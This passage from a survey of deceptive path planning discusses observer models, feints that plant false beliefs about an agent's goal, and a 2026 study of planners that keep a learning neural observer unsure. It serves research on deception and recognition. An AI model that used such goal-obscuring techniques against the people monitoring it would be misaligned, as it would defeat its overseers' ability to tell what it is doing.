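A recogniser of this kind also can't represent a false belief about a third agent's beliefs. The driver might want the police to think that the robber has fallen for the feint when he hasn't, which in symbols is B_r ¬e ∧ B_p B_r e, where p stands for the police. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) partly addresses this. Its planner tracks two observers at once, so that it can reveal the goal to a friend and hide it from an enemy. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans for several observers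 who each see only part of the route. But two separate sets of probabilities about the goal don't represent what a friend thinks an enemy believes, which is a further level of belief.

The restriction to goals is less fundamental. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes agents that use their movements to inform an observer about the surroundings, such as where an intruder is. A patrol that can reveal an intruder's position by moving towards him could presumably also suggest that there is an intruder when there isn't.

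Conversely, the ordinary epistemic model can represent that the robber believes the goal is the east bank, but not how sure he is. It therefore can't distinguish the feint, which adds two blocks and makes him 88% sure, from the detour, which adds six and makes him 99.8% sure. This matters if the robber will move his gang only when he is 95% sure, because the feint would then fail.

Path planners are faster because they solve a narrower problem. Once they have the probability for every corner, they can discard the corners where the real goal is the most likely one and run an ordinary shortest-path search on the rest. The map stays the same size throughout, whereas epistemic states can keep growing.

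### Observers who learn

Both approaches usually fix in advance how the observer will interpret what happens. Masters and Sardina admit that their observer is naive, in that it doesn't expect deception. They think this is reasonable for a first encounter, but expect that an observer would adapt after meeting the same traveller repeatedly. Van Ditmarsch's listeners likewise keep trusting a speaker they have caught lying.

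Masters and Sardina's paper on irrational agents offers a more cautious recogniser. It lowers β when a route is wasteful for every goal, so its probabilities even out. In one test, a traveller headed for a goal and then kept circling back to the same spot. The recogniser gave that goal a probability of 0.98 on the first visit, but by the tenth it gave each of the three goals about a third. It wouldn't detect the feint in time, though, because the van follows a shortest route to the east bank for seven blocks and nothing looks wasteful until it turns west.

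Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested what happens when the observer learns from experience. Travellers crossed grids with obstacles and five possible goals, 400 times in a row. The observer was a neural network trained on shortest paths. On each trip, it saw roughly the first half of the route and guessed the goal. It then saw the whole route and the true destination, and adjusted accordingly.

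Methods that produced a fixed kind of deceptive path worked well at first but steadily became less effective. By the last trip, the observer identified the real goal early in the route. A traveller that adjusted after every trip to the observer's latest guesses also fell behind, because the observer had always learned more by the next trip.

Cao and colleagues' own method makes the same adjustments after each trip. After every two trips, it also changes the starting point for later adjustments, so that they work better against an observer that keeps changing. Over the 400 trips, it kept the probability of the real goal lower than any other method, though its paths were slightly longer. In a version where pirates chased the traveller to the most likely goal, they caught the traveller more often as the observer learned, whichever method was used, but the catch rate rose most slowly with Cao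 and colleagues' method.

Their explanation for the improvement is less certain than the result. The proof that the method anticipates the observer relies on a second-order term, but the version they ran uses a first-order approximation to save computation. The paper is also unclear about whether the real goal changed between trips. If it stayed the same, the observer could learn which destination the traveller favours without learning anything about feints.

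The set-up gives both sides information they wouldn't normally have, because the robber sees every completed route and the driver sees the robber's predictions. The method rewards the traveller for lowering the probability of the real goal and for making the observer's probabilities more equal, so the aim is to leave the observer unsure.

It is harder to maintain a false belief in an observer who learns. Suppose the van visits both banks equally often and always starts by driving a block east. A robber who has watched enough trips will learn that this block tells him nothing and consider both banks equally likely again. If the van starts east only when it is going west, he will learn to expect it at the west bank when it starts east. Feints can still create a false belief if they are rare. If nine out of ten trips that start east end at the east bank, the robber has good reason to expect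 the van there, so it avoids him on the one trip that goes west.

The same would apply to a planner that lies. A breadth-first search given the same problem every morning would normally return the same lie, and the event model would predict that the lie works each time. To plan for the second morning, the modeller has to change the starting state, or the listener's ranking of honest and dishonest events, to reflect what the listener found out on the first.
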